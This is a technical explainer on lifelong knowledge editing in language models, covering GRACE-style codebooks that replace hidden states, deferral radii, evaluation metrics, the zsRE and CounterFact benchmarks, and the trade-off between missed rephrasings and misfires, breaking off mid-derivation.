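# Editing a language model's knowledge by replacing hidden states at inference: sequential edits and rephrased queries

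## The task: correcting a deployed model one error at a time

Model editing changes particular answers of a trained language model without retraining the whole model. It is meant for errors that surface after release, such as an invented fact or the name of an office-holder who has since left office. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with Boris Johnson, when the editor wants Keir Starmer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge editing among the ways that understanding a model's internals could support AI safety.

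Retraining on better data could also remove such an error, but it is too expensive to do for a single wrong answer. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of one model, LLaMA, at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than $2.4 million. Errors also turn up one at a time while people use the model, and some, such as hate speech, need correcting before the next release. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore study lifelong editing, in which the same model receives hundreds or thousands of corrections in a row, each as soon as its error appears. Their method, GRACE, leaves the model's weights (the numbers set in training) unchanged. An added module stores the corrections and replaces one of the model's internal vectors with another when a matching query comes in.

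### Hidden states and layers

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a mid-sized model such as LLaMA-2-7B. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of layer $l$ on token $i$ as a sum:

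$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l-1)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ from the layer below. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of attention, which uses the hidden states of token $i$ and the tokens before it. Only attention moves information between positions. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the feed-forward part, a small two-layer network (often called the MLP) that processes each position separately. Because each layer adds to the old state, it doesn't have to recompute what earlier layers computed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes a persistent state to which the layers add small updates. After the top layer, the model computes the next token's probabilities from the last token's hidden state alone.

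A change to one hidden state therefore affects later computation. Suppose a program overwrites the state of token $i$ at layer $l$ with another vector and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Every state of token $i$ at later layers then builds on the new vector, and attention can carry its effect to the tokens that come after. The states of earlier tokens and all states at lower layers stay the same. If token $i$ is the last one in the prompt, the model predicts the first token of the answer from a state built on the new vector.

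Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing to measure how much one hidden state among hundreds can affect a model's answer. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right continuation is "Seattle", and recorded all its hidden states. In a second run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name to obscure what the sentence was about. In a third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its recorded value. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. States in the top layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected so close to the output.

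In the same experiment, restoring only the feed-forward contribution at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention alone. Meng and colleagues infer that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Causal tracing is not yet a way to edit the model, because it restores a vector the model had computed for an answer it could already give. A new answer requires a vector found by training.

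### The problem stated formally

Let $f_0$ be the model as deployed. Corrections arrive as pairs $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$, where $x_t$ is a query that the model got wrong and $y_t$ is the answer it should give. At each step an editor takes the current model and one pair and returns a new model:

$$f_t = \text{Edit}(f_{t-1}, x_t, y_t)$$

Hartvigsen and colleagues want $f_t$ to give the new answer to $x_t$, to keep the answers from all earlier edits, and to behave as $f_0$ did on its training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, state the last requirement more broadly, for every query outside the edits. Write $S_i$ for the scope of edit $i$, the set of queries whose answers that edit ought to change. The condition then comes to

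$$f_t(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \in S_i \text{ for some } i \le t \\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line compares the edited model with $f_0$, not $f_{t-1}$. An editor that does slight harm at each step can therefore pass a comparison with $f_{t-1}$ at every step and still fail the second line after a thousand edits. The first line assumes that no query falls in two scopes with different answers. Such queries can occur in practice (a country may change its prime minister twice), and the editor then needs a rule for which edit applies.

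The harder problem is that the editor is not given $S_i$. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and counts a query as in scope if it pertains to an edited triple. A person can easily apply that rule, but an editor in the setting of Hartvigsen and colleagues has only $x_t$ and $y_t$, and so only one wording of one question. They exclude other data for practical reasons, because the original training data is often proprietary or too large to handle, and someone would have to collect alternative wordings for every error. Some later methods do train on rephrasings beforehand, which makes their task easier and their scores hard to compare with GRACE's.

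### One edit and the queries around it

Wang and colleagues illustrate the condition with an example from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. The edit is meant to make the model answer "South America" to a question about Berkner Island.

| Kind of query | Wording | Answer wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited query | Which continent is Berkner Island in? | South America |
| Rephrasing | On which continent is Berkner Island located? | South America |
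| Lookalike prompt | Which continent is Baffin Island in? | Same as before |
| Unrelated question | who gets the golden boot if its a tie? | Same as before |

The Baffin Island question is invented, because zsRE has no lookalike prompts (prompts that share words with the edited query but ask about something else). Berkner Island is part of Antarctica, so the requested answer is false. This doesn't affect the test, because the benchmark measures whether the model gives the answer that the edit prescribes.

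The unrelated question is easy to tell apart from the edit, but the lookalike is harder because it differs from the edited query by only one word. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the lookalike looks closer to the edit than the rephrasing does. The edited prompt is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The rephrasing, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", changes the word order, while the lookalike, "The twin city of Portsmouth is", changes only the city's name. An editor that relied on surface resemblance would change the answer for Portsmouth and leave the answer to the rephrased Pittsburgh query unchanged.

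### Reliability, paraphrase generalisation and locality

Three measures follow from the formal condition. Take $T$ edits. For edit $t$, let $x_t$ be the edited query, $x'_t$ a rephrasing of it, and $x_t^{\text{loc}}$ a query outside its scope. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues define

$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big(f_T(x_t) = y_t\big)$$

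$$\text{Paraphrase generalisation} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big(f_T(x'_t) = y_t\big)$$

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big(f_T(x_t^{\text{loc}}) = f_0(x_t^{\text{loc}})\big)$$

All three metrics use $f_T$, the model after the last edit. If edit 600 undoes edit 3, edit 3 counts as a failure even if it worked at first. Locality measures only agreement with the original model $f_0$, so if $f_0$ was wrong about the golden boot, the edited model has to give the same wrong answer.

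Some papers call reliability "edit success" or "efficacy", and call locality "specificity" or "retain rate". Hartvigsen and colleagues measure success right after an edit separately from the "edit retention rate" at the end of the sequence. Instead of locality, they report a "test retention rate", the model's accuracy on its original test data.

Papers also differ in what they count as giving an answer, and the differences can mislead readers. In their own dataset, CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, even when a third word is more probable than both and the model would print that instead. A score under this rule therefore does not show that a user would see the correction. Liu and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires the new answer to be the model's top choice.

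Averages over the three measures need the same care. In the zsRE tests of Jung and colleagues, an unedited model averages 0.52 because its locality is perfect by definition and it already gives the requested answer to 28 per cent of the questions. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which penalises a low score on any one measure more heavily. An editor with perfect reliability and locality that misses every rephrasing gets an arithmetic mean of 0.67 and a geometric mean of zero.

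### zsRE and CounterFact

Two datasets dominate the literature. The older, zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with answers and rephrasings. The version that Wang and colleagues use has 163,196 records for training and 19,086 for testing, of which they sample a thousand or more as a stream of edits. Its unrelated questions come from Natural Questions, a separate dataset of search engine queries, which is why a question about the golden boot is paired with one about Berkner Island.

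Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they found zsRE too easy. Each of its 21,919 records requests a false fact, so that the model starts out giving the new answer a low probability. Jung and colleagues' unedited model already gives the requested answer for 28 per cent of zsRE edits, but for under 1 per cent of CounterFact edits. One CounterFact record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and includes two rephrasings, one of which is "Gazi University is headquartered in". To test locality, Meng and colleagues searched the Wikidata database for other subjects that share the original answer and drew ten prompts about them. One such prompt is about the headquarters of the Turkish Red Crescent, which is also in Ankara, and the model would wrongly answer Glasgow if the edit spilled over.

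Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because they expected the neighbours' hidden states to lie close to those of the edited subject, where damage is most likely. Their results support this. When they edited GPT-2 XL by plain fine-tuning (further training of a single layer on the one new fact), its accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent. On CounterFact, the share of neighbouring prompts for which the old answer was more probable than the new one fell from 78.1 to 40.4 per cent. The two drops are not strictly comparable because the scoring rules differ, but zsRE's unrelated questions are a poor test of locality because accuracy on them barely changes despite this much spillover.

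The contrast is even sharper for modules that store edits outside the weights. Such a module does harm only when it mistakes a query for one it has stored, and almost any sensible comparison can distinguish the golden boot from Berkner Island. Rizwan and colleagues note that these methods reach high locality on zsRE relatively easily. On CounterFact, a module that matches too loosely gives Portsmouth the twin city meant for Pittsburgh, while one that matches too strictly misses the rephrased query. A locality of 1.00 on zsRE is therefore weak evidence that an editor can limit an edit to the queries it should affect.

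### Why researchers looked beyond the weights

One way to correct a fact is to edit the feed-forward weights, where the old fact seems to be stored. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced along with CounterFact, treats a feed-forward matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a vector $k$ representing the subject to a vector $v = Wk$ carrying the fact. The editor computes a small change $\Delta$ such that $(W + \Delta)k$ equals the vector for the new fact. One such edit works well, but every other query also passes through $W + \Delta$, and the next edit starts from the already altered matrix. On LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues found that ROME's reliability fell from 0.85 after one edit to 0.01 after a thousand. Meng and colleagues said they designed ROME for single facts, and newer weight editors remain usable for far more edits (Liu and colleagues run theirs through 10,000 in sequence). Still,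 each of them has to limit the damage that changing the weights can cause. If the weights stay fixed and the corrections live in a separate module, a query that matches no stored edit gets exactly the computation it got before, but the method then depends on matching queries to edits correctly.

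## Writing an edit: the stored key and the trained replacement

GRACE set the pattern for correcting a model through its hidden states. It attaches to one layer of a frozen model and stores edits there in a list called the codebook. Each entry has a key, an edit target and a deferral radius. The key is the hidden state that the faulty query produced at that layer. The edit target, which papers call the value, is a vector trained to make the model give the right answer. The radius is a number that sets how close a new query's hidden state must be to the key for the edit to apply.

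### One edit, step by step

Take the prompt "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", which should now lead to Keir Starmer. Hartvigsen and colleagues write the edit in four steps:

1. Run the query and record the vector that enters the chosen layer at the last token, "is". This vector becomes the key $k$. The word "is" means little by itself, but attention has already mixed in information from the earlier tokens, so the same word at the end of a sentence about France would give a different vector.
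2. Create a new vector $v$, as long as the layer's output, and fill it with random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. Run the query again with $v$ in place of the layer's output at the last token. Measure how improbable the model finds "Keir Starmer", and change $v$ slightly in the direction that makes the answer more probable. Repeat this up to 100 times, leaving every weight of the model as it is.
4. Store $k$, $v$ and a starting radius $\epsilon$ in the codebook, together with the answer.

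For a model that generates text, the third step searches for

$$v = \arg\min_{v'} \; -\sum_{j} \log P\big(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j};\, v'\big)$$

where $x$ is the query, $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the wanted answer, $y_{<j}$ are the answer tokens before it, and $v'$ stands in for the layer's output at the end of the prompt. No formula gives the best vector directly, because the probability of the answer is a nonlinear function of it. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026), which trains vectors in a similar way, also relies on a short gradient search for this reason.

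Once the entry is in place, the layer works as follows. Let $h^{l-1}$ be the vector that enters it, $g^l$ its ordinary computation, $d$ the Euclidean distance, and $i^*$ the entry whose key lies nearest to $h^{l-1}$:

$$h^{l} = \begin{cases} v_{i^*} & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k_{i^*}) < \epsilon_{i^*} \\ g^{l}(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same query produces the same key, at distance zero, and so receives the trained vector.

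Hartvigsen and colleagues needed a learning rate of 1.0 to train the replacement vector, a hundred times the rate that worked best for fine-tuning, because they could change the output only through one vector at one layer. On the question-answering and classification tasks, they stopped training as soon as the model gave the right answer. Starting from the layer's own output instead of random numbers made little difference at an early layer of their question-answering model.

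A hundred training steps are not always enough. Fang and colleagues ran GRACE with its published settings on newer models and measured a reliability of at least 0.99 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.46 on SEA-LION, a 32-billion-parameter model, after 100 edits. An edited query in its original wording lies at distance zero from its own key, so the fault is more likely in the trained vector than in the lookup. Their method, HoReN, reached 1.00 at the same layer with a lower learning rate and a vector that it adds to the layer's output. Edits at that layer could therefore produce the right answers, and the problem was probably how GRACE trained or inserted its vectors. Hartvigsen and colleagues had noticed a similar failure at a late layer of their smallest model and suggested training for longer.

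### Replacing the state or adding to it

The equation above makes it look as if GRACE overwrites everything the model knows about the query at that token. In practice, the "layer" that GRACE wraps is usually a single matrix inside the feed-forward part. *DOW-KE* (2026), a weight-editing paper, gives a clear account of this part. It first computes a wide inner vector, and a second matrix, the down-projection, then turns that vector into an increment of ordinary width, which the model adds to the running hidden state. Fang and colleagues attach GRACE to the down-projection. At the last prompt token $n$, the sum that makes up the hidden state then changes from $h_n^{(l-1)} + a_n^{(l)} + m_n^{(l)}$ to

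$$h_n^{(l)} = h_n^{(l-1)} + a_n^{(l)} + v$$

GRACE discards only the feed-forward contribution $m_n^{(l)}$. The state from the layer below and the output of attention both survive. HoReN keeps the feed-forward contribution as well and adds its vector on top:

$$h_n^{(l)} = h_n^{(l-1)} + a_n^{(l)} + m_n^{(l)} + v$$

Adding a vector and replacing are interchangeable for the edited query, since an added vector equal to the replacement minus $m_n^{(l)}$ gives the same state. They differ when another wording triggers the edit. Under addition, the new wording's feed-forward contribution stays in the sum, so the result shifts from the trained state by the difference between the two wordings' contributions. Replacement removes that source of variation. However, addition preserves whatever else the layer computed about the query, and training can start with a zero vector, which leaves the model's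 behavior unchanged. Fang and colleagues compare several ways of matching queries and two kinds of edit target, but they don't compare adding with replacing, so HoReN's advantage over GRACE isn't evidence that either is better.

The distinction also matters less in theory than the names suggest. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this whole family of methods as adding a change $\Delta h$ to the hidden state when a stored key is near. It notes that a weight edit also adds to the hidden state, because changing the down-projection by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W$ times the layer's inner vector. However, a weight edit makes its addition on every query, while a codebook does so only when the query matches a stored key.

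The vector has to be strong enough to override the old answer, however it is inserted. The *Self-Keyed* paper multiplies its added vectors by an adjustable strength before writing them into a weight matrix. A larger strength makes recall more reliable but moves the hidden state farther from its value in the unedited model, which risks disrupting the model's other behaviour.

### Choosing the layer and the token

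The layer that GRACE edits needs inputs that distinguish one query from another, and enough layers above it to turn the new vector into an answer. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that the middle of T5, a small question-answering model, worked best. Edits at blocks 2 and 4 (a block is one of the repeated layers) lasted and also applied to rephrased questions, while edits at block 6 with small radii did not apply to rephrased questions at all. In GPT2-XL, edits after the thirty-sixth of 48 layers succeeded less consistently. The paper's appendices disagree about which T5 block produced the main results, with one naming block 4 and the other block 7, the last in the encoder. This matters because block 7 was much harder to edit in their tests.

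*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes the key from one layer and changes the computation in others. In BERT, a text classifier, the key comes from layer 4 and the changes are made in layers 9 to 11. In a test of keys from three layers of T5-small, those from the first layer did far more harm to unrelated questions than those from higher layers, which fits the view that the lowest layers represent the pattern of a sentence more than its meaning. Rizwan and colleagues nonetheless take their keys from layer 2, after comparing how each layer places rephrasings and lookalikes. Their method, PENME, needs no layers above the key because it doesn't change the model's computation.

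The last prompt token is a natural source for the key in a left-to-right model because it is the only position that can draw on the whole prompt. It also suits the lifelong setting, because the editor receives only a query and an answer, with nothing marking which words name the subject. But its vector may reflect how the sentence happens to end. HoReN instead averages the vectors of the last 50 or 60 per cent of the prompt's tokens.

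A second choice is whether $v$ should replace the output at every token or only at the last one. For classification, Hartvigsen and colleagues found it reasonable to replace every token's output, because this gives $v$ strong control over the model's output and makes $v$ easy to train. For text generation, they replace only the last token's output. In their tests on block 2 of T5, replacing only the last retained edits as well as the other options and did less damage to performance on the original test questions. At block 7 the ranking was reversed, but too few edits succeeded there for the comparison to be informative.

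Research on where models process facts also supports using the last token. Liu, Zhong and colleagues traced which internal features contribute to a model's original answer on 1,000 CounterFact prompts, in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. About half of the important features were at the last prompt token, and over three quarters were at either that token or the last token of the subject. Earlier causal tracing had found strong effects at the end of the prompt in the top layers, where current versions of GRACE usually make their edits.

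### How one changed state affects a whole answer

"Keir Starmer" is more than one token, but GRACE changes only one state, at the end of the prompt. The first token of the answer follows directly from the new vector $v$. This vector can also influence later tokens, because the word "Keir" becomes part of the input and makes "Starmer" more likely, and because attention in the layers above the edit lets each new token draw on the changed state.

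Training accounts for both routes because its objective sums over all the tokens of the answer. How much information attention can carry to later tokens depends on the edited layer. Fang and colleagues edit layer 29 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, so later tokens can draw on the new vector in only two layers. In T5, an encoder processes the question and a decoder generates the answer, using the encoder's final states at every step. The decoder can therefore draw on an edit in the encoder throughout the answer, which may make T5 an easier case than today's models, which have no separate encoder.

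### Storing a vector, a text string or an adapter

A codebook entry can hold text instead of a vector. PENME stores the answer as a string and, when a query matches, returns it and stops the computation. This skips most of the forward pass and reproduces the answer exactly. But the query gets the same string even when it needs a full sentence or a response that only mentions the fact in passing. For longer outputs, Rizwan and colleagues put the retrieved fact into a new prompt and have the model generate the output.

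*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) argues against changing hidden states. Its method, INLAY, also stores the answer as a sequence of tokens, and at each step it raises the output score of the next stored token until it is the highest. This changes only one score, whereas a change to a hidden state passes through the output matrix and shifts the scores of all tokens in ways that are hard to bound. The argument is sound for queries that match, but neither approach changes anything for queries that don't.

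MELO instead stores an index that points to a small adapter called a LoRA block. This is a pair of thin matrices whose product the model adds to one of its frozen weight matrices. Their shared inner width is called the rank. An adapter changes how the layer treats every token, not just the last one in the prompt, which gives it more capacity to produce a long or complicated answer. MELO also trains one adapter for a whole batch of edits, 100 at a time in its efficiency test. On T5-small it wrote 2,464 edits a minute, compared with 48 for GRACE. However, edits have to wait for a batch to fill, which conflicts with the aim of correcting each error as soon as it appears.

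For short answers, the extra capacity seems to help little. Fang and colleagues tested HoReN with either a plain vector or a rank-4 adapter for each edit, and the overall scores of the two versions never differed by more than 0.01 on up to 1,000 zsRE edits. *LadderEdit* (2026), which stores every edit as a small weight update, found that about 80 per cent of 2,000 edits on zsRE and CounterFact needed only rank 1, the smallest possible.

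### What an edit costs to store

An entry takes as many numbers as the key and the edit target have dimensions, plus one for the radius. In the T5 model of Hartvigsen and colleagues, this comes to 1,024 + 512 + 1 = 1,537 numbers per entry. A codebook of 500 entries holds 768,500 numbers, or 1.3 per cent of the model's 60 million parameters. With 4,096-dimensional states, which are typical of a 7-billion-parameter model, one edit takes

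$$4{,}096 + 4{,}096 + 1 = 8{,}193$$

numbers. Ten thousand edits take about 82 million, roughly 1.2 per cent of the model, or some 164 megabytes at two bytes per number.

The real figure can be higher, because the input to a down-projection is wider than its output. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, Fang and colleagues report 4.10 million numbers per 1,000 GRACE edits, excluding the keys, which they estimate would roughly double the count. But WISE, another editor in their comparison, copies the same down-projection matrix, and that copy has 58.72 million numbers, which is 4,096 times 14,336. A module that stored the full 14,336-number input as its key would need 14,336 + 4,096 + 1 = 18,433 numbers per edit. Ten thousand edits would then take 184 million numbers, about 2.3 per cent of the model.

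Adapters can require more or fewer stored numbers than vectors, depending on how many edits share an adapter. HoReN's version with one adapter per edit needs 32.64 million numbers per 1,000 edits, against 4.09 million for plain vectors. MELO shares adapters between edits and needs 0.12 million on T5-small, where Yu and colleagues report 0.51 million for GRACE. Both T5-small figures count only the trained parts and exclude the keys, which MELO also stores for every edit.

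### GRACE's original experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three tasks. The first was question answering with T5, using 1,000 edits from zsRE. The second was classifying US Supreme Court documents by topic with BERT. They had trained BERT on cases from 1946 to 1982 and corrected its errors on later cases, for which the classification rules had changed. The third used 238 Wikipedia-style biographies that GPT-3 had written with invented facts. In each of 1,392 edits, GPT2-XL received the text up to a false sentence, and the target output was the corresponding sentence from the real article.

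The GRACE paper compares its method with seven others. Three are forms of fine-tuning: plain fine-tuning, a version that protects important weights (EWC), and a version that periodically retrains on all past edits. MEND trains a second network to predict weight changes. Defer, a simplified version of an earlier editor called SERAC, uses a small trained network to decide when to override the model. Memory blends 50 trained vectors instead of picking one. ROME works only on GPT models, so the paper tests it only on the biographies.

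The table gives the edit retention rate ("edits") and the test retention rate ("original test") after the last edit, along with the unedited model's scores on the same data. Question answering uses F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, and the court task uses accuracy. The biographies use perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Method | zsRE: edits | zsRE: original test | Court: edits | Court: original test | Biographies: edits (lower is better) | Biographies: original test (lower is better) |
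|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 132.7 | 15.98 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 28.14 | 1,449.3 |
| Fine-tuning, EWC | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 29.24 | 1,485.7 |
| Fine-tuning, retraining | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 35.34 | 2,394.3 |
| MEND | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1,754.9 | 1,369.8 |
| Defer | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 133.3 | 8,183.7 |
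| Memory | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 79.30 | 25.47 |
| ROME | – | – | – | – | 103.82 | 30.28 |
| GRACE | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 7.14 | 15.84 |

GRACE was the only method that kept its edits without badly damaging the model on every task. Retraining on all past edits preserved slightly more of them on zsRE and the court documents, but led to much worse performance on the original test data. The comparison somewhat disadvantages MEND and Defer, which were designed to rely on extra training data that was unavailable in this setting.

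The court results also show that frozen weights don't guarantee unchanged answers. BERT's accuracy on its original test documents fell from 0.99 to 0.81. GRACE only changes the model's output when an entry applies, so at least 18% of those documents must have received a vector meant for another document.

Perplexity on the biographies measures how much probability the model assigns to each word of the correct sentence, given the correct words before it. A perplexity of 7.14 is much better than 132.7, but it doesn't show that the model would write the sentence unaided. Yu and colleagues later lowered it to 1.04 with MELO's adapters, with slightly worse perplexity on ordinary web text (17.45 against GRACE's 15.84). An adapter's extra capacity does seem to help here, where the edits must store whole sentences.

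The thousand zsRE edits came from 200 questions with five wordings each, and GRACE covered them with 137 keys. A separate test of unseen wordings used ten wordings per question, split at random into edits and held-out queries. A held-out query could therefore match any of several stored wordings of the same question, while a user who reports an error usually supplies just one. None of the three tasks included lookalike prompts like those in CounterFact.

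The models were also small, at 60 million, 110 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and only T5 answered questions. When Rizwan and colleagues reran GRACE on zsRE, its paraphrase generalisation was 0.993 on T5-small, 0.010 on GPT2-XL and 0.000 on Llama-2-7b.

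## Deciding whether a stored edit applies

A trained vector takes effect only when the module inserts it, so the module must decide for each query whether to insert one. Most queries to a deployed model are unrelated to any edit, so the module should usually insert nothing.

### The radius rule

GRACE applies an edit only if the query's hidden state lies within the radius of the nearest key. Otherwise the layer runs as it did before any editing, which Hartvigsen and colleagues call deferral.

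Because GRACE checks only the nearest key's radius, a query can lie inside another key's radius and still get no edit. Suppose a query is at distance 2 from key A, whose radius is 1, and at distance 3 from key B, whose radius is 5. The query is within B's radius, but A is nearer and its radius doesn't reach the query, so the model runs unchanged. The formula that Rizwan and colleagues give for PENME would apply B's edit here, but their pseudocode follows GRACE. The formula and the pseudocode give different results only when radii are unequal. GRACE starts every key in a codebook with the same radius (0.5 for the zsRE edits, 1.0 for the court documents and biographies), but it widens or narrows individual radii as it adds edits nearby.

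Other methods also find the best match first and then accept or reject it, but they measure closeness differently. HoReN compares directions instead of distances. It takes the key with the highest cosine similarity to the query and applies that key's edit if the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which uses a trained classifier to estimate the probability that a query falls in the scope of each stored edit. SERAC applies the edit with the highest probability if that probability is at least 0.5.

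A radius or threshold that works for one model can fail for another. Fang and colleagues chose similarity thresholds of 0.80 to 0.85 for LLaMA-based models and 0.55 to 0.60 for Qwen-based models. A threshold of 0.85 on a Qwen-based model would probably reject many rephrasings that 0.55 would accept.

### Misses and misfires

The rule can fail in two ways. In a miss, the module applies no edit to an in-scope query, so the user gets the old, faulty answer. In a misfire, the module applies an edit to an out-of-scope query, like the Portsmouth prompt, or applies the wrong edit to an in-scope one.

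A miss leaves the model no worse than before the edit, while a misfire can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* warns that a module gives these wrong answers confidently, with nothing to alert the user. A miss is just as hard to notice, because whoever made the edit believes the error is fixed.

Benchmarks usually test about as many unrelated queries as rephrasings, but a deployed module receives far more unrelated queries and so has many more chances to misfire. Suppose that 1,000 of a million queries fall in the scope of some edit. A detector that misses 10 per cent of these and misfires on 1 per cent of the rest produces 100 misses and 9,990 misfires. On a benchmark, the same detector would score 0.90 for recognising rephrasings and 0.99 for locality.

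### Why a wider radius helps and harms

Take one key with radius $\epsilon$. Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the distance from the key to a randomly chosen rephrasing of the edited query, and $D_{\text{out}}$ the distance to a randomly chosen query out of scope. The share of each kind that falls inside the radius is

$$A(\epsilon) = P(D_{\text{in}} < \epsilon), \qquad B(\epsilon) = P(D_{\text{out}} < \epsilon)$$

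A rephrasing outside the radius gets the unedited model's answer, so paraphrase generalisation is at most $A(\epsilon)$, ignoring rephrasings that the unedited model already answers as requested. It can be lower because the trained vector may fail to produce the requested answer under a new wording. Similarly, the loss of locality is at most $B(\epsilon)$, and is close to $B(\epsilon)$ if the edit target nearly always changes the answer.

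Any query within a radius of 2 is also within a radius of 3, so $A$ and $B$ can never fall as $\epsilon$ grows. A wider radius reduces misses but risks more misfires, and a narrower one does the reverse. Reducing both requires changing the distances themselves, by comparing queries with a different vector or distance measure.

Ideally, there is a range of radii that include every rephrasing and no other query. No such range exists if a lookalike prompt is closer to the key than a true rephrasing is. The following example uses invented distances, and the edited prompt is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is".

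| Radius | "Pittsburgh's twin city is" (distance 3) | "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" (distance 6) | "The twin city of Portsmouth is" (distance 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Miss | Miss | Unchanged |
| 3.5 | Edit applied | Miss | Unchanged |
| 5 | Edit applied | Miss | Misfire |
| 7 | Edit applied | Edit applied | Misfire |

To catch the second rephrasing, the radius has to exceed 6. To leave Portsmouth alone, it can't exceed 4.

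Such cases are common in real models. Rizwan and colleagues compared the layer 2 hidden states of an edited prompt, a rephrasing and a lookalike for each of 500 CounterFact records. The lookalike was nearer to the edited prompt than the rephrasing was in 46 per cent of cases for T5-small, 10 per cent for GPT2-XL and 11 per cent for Llama-2-7b. In each of these cases, any radius gives at least one error.

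A single radius for all keys can fail even when each key's rephrasings are closer to it than its lookalikes are. If one key has a rephrasing at distance 2 and a lookalike at 3, and another has them at 5 and 7, the first needs a radius between 2 and 3 and the second a radius between 5 and 7, so no single radius suits both. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) investigated GRACE's poor generalisation in CodeLlama, a code-writing model, by comparing the distance from each edited request to a rephrasing with the distance to a request that the edit should not affect. The two sets of distances overlapped so heavily that no fixed radius could separate them.

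### Two experiments that varied the radius

Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 sequential edits to T5, using several starting radii, including 0.1 and 3.0. They drew the edits from 1,000 zsRE questions and held out about half of the wordings. After each edit, they counted the keys and measured accuracy on the model's original test questions, past edits and all the held-out wordings.

The model kept its original accuracy best with the small radius, but most edits needed a new key. With the large radius, the model answered more of the held-out wordings correctly and the codebook stayed smaller. In a shorter test on up to 1,000 edits, larger radii lowered accuracy on the original questions and on past edits. The loss on past edits suggests that wide radii also make edits interfere with each other, so that a query corrected earlier receives a vector trained for a different question.

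Raising the starting radius above 6.0 did not change performance. This is probably because GRACE shrinks radii when two neighbouring keys have different answers, which makes the starting value matter less.

In a separate analysis of 1,000 inputs with a starting radius of 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 keys, and 60 per cent of the held-out wordings fell inside at least one key's radius. Many narrow keys can therefore cover a good share of rephrasings. Coverage should be lower when each question is reported only once, because this codebook could hold several wordings of the same question.

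PENME has a more direct test of the trade-off. Its codebook gives every edit its own radius:

$$\delta_i = \max_j \lVert x_i - p_{ij} \rVert + \tau$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the edited prompt, the $p_{ij}$ are the vectors of its training rephrasings, and $\tau$ is an allowance for rephrasings not seen in training. The vectors come from a small network trained to move rephrasings closer to the edit and lookalikes farther away. Rizwan and colleagues varied $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.20 in steps of 0.01 on GPT2-XL, T5-small and Llama-2-7b. Low values gave near-perfect locality but poor paraphrase generalisation. As $\tau$ rose, generalisation improved and locality gradually fell.

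The sweep measures the matching itself rather than the model's output, so its results don't depend on whether the trained vector works. A rephrasing counts as a success if it matches the right edit and lies inside that edit's radius. An irrelevant prompt counts as a success if it lies outside the radius of the edit it matches. The sweep also shows that the trade-off between accepting rephrasings and rejecting irrelevant prompts remains after training has improved the distances, though the balance point can be much better.

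### How misfires grow with the number of keys

Each new key adds another region of hidden states in which a query triggers an edit. Suppose that every key catches a given unrelated query with probability $p$, independently of the other keys. With $n$ keys, the probability that at least one of them catches it is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

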